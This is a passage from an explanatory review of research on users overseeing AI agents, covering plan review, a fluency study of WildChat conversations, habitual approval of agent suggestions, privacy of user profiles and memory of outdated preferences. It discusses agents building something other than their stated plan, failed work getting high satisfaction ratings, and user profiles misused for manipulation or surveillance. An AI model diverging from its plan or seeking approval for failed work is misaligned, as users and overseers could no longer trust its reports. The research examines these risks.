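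The traveller in this test had fixed preferences from the start, unlike people who work out what they want by reacting to drafts. Shen and colleagues describe an analyst who asks an agent to explore a survey about coffee and receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code. The analyst doesn't notice the report's wrong assumptions and can't think of useful questions to ask about it. Showing the analyst a few charts at a time might have worked better, but the traveller simulation can't show whether it would.

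The evidence on showing users a plan before the agent starts work is mostly observational. Developers in *SWE-chat* often stopped Claude Code once they had read its plan, and the students who regretted an email had wanted to see it first. A plan lets the user catch a wrong guess before the agent acts on it. It protects much less against an agent that promises one thing in the plan, such as numbered pages, and builds another, unless somebody compares the result with the plan.

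### What fluent users do

Users can also change how they work with a model. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. In 93% of the conversations with the highest rating, the user worked with ChatGPT step by step, refining the goal and questioning its answers. Users did this in less than 1% of the conversations with the lowest rating, where they tended to accept whatever ChatGPT gave them.

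The most fluent users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the fluent users' failures were fully visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Fluent users were also more likely to recover at least part of what they wanted.

Fluent users noticed far more failures, but they still missed many. Failures that stayed completely hidden affected about 14% of the most fluent users' conversations and 21% of the least fluent users'. Including conversations where only part of the failure was hidden raises the share for the most fluent users to 26% and leaves the share for the least fluent at 21%.

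The link between fluency and visible failures is also partly built into the definitions. Objecting to a bad answer makes a user count as more fluent, and it also makes the failure visible. The study used real conversations, but nobody taught a randomly chosen group of users to push back and compared them with the rest. It therefore can't show that people would get better results by copying fluent users, although doing so takes little effort. Pushing back can expose any of the four failures after it happens, if the user can tell that something is wrong.

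### Approval, privacy and changed minds

Plans, questions and suggestions work only if somebody reads them. Developers accepted three quarters of the *ToM-SWE* suggestions unchanged, which may be because the suggestions were good or because the developers had got used to clicking "Accept". The professional analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly went along with an agent whose preference was random. Researchers could test for habit by occasionally inserting a wrong suggestion and counting how many people catch it.

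User satisfaction is a risky substitute for that kind of check. With Claude Sonnet 4, the simulated developers in *ToM-SWE* gave a high rating to a failed attempt in 21.5% of sessions when the agent had a model of the user, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these sessions and concluded that the ratings reflected careful work and clear communication. They saw no sign that the agent had misled anyone. But an agent trained mainly to satisfy people could learn to get high ratings for failed work.

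Zhou and colleagues note that a detailed profile of someone's habits could also be used for manipulation or unauthorised surveillance. They recommend that users give consent, know what the system stores and be able to delete it. They also suggest keeping the profile on the user's own computer while the coding agent runs elsewhere. This would limit who can read the whole profile, though the agent would still receive whatever conclusions it needed for the task.

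Memory can also preserve a wish that the user no longer has, or never really had. Shen and colleagues describe a client who has just bought a first home and had a first child. The client tells an agent about their financial goals and how much risk they can accept. After talking to colleagues, the client realises that this self-assessment was wrong and asks for safer investments. The agent can't reconcile the new answers with the old ones and gives contradictory advice. Better memory could make this worse, because the agent would have more evidence for the preferences the client had just rejected. It would need to treat the correction as a reason to reconsider its earlier conclusions, and the client would need to be able to see them.
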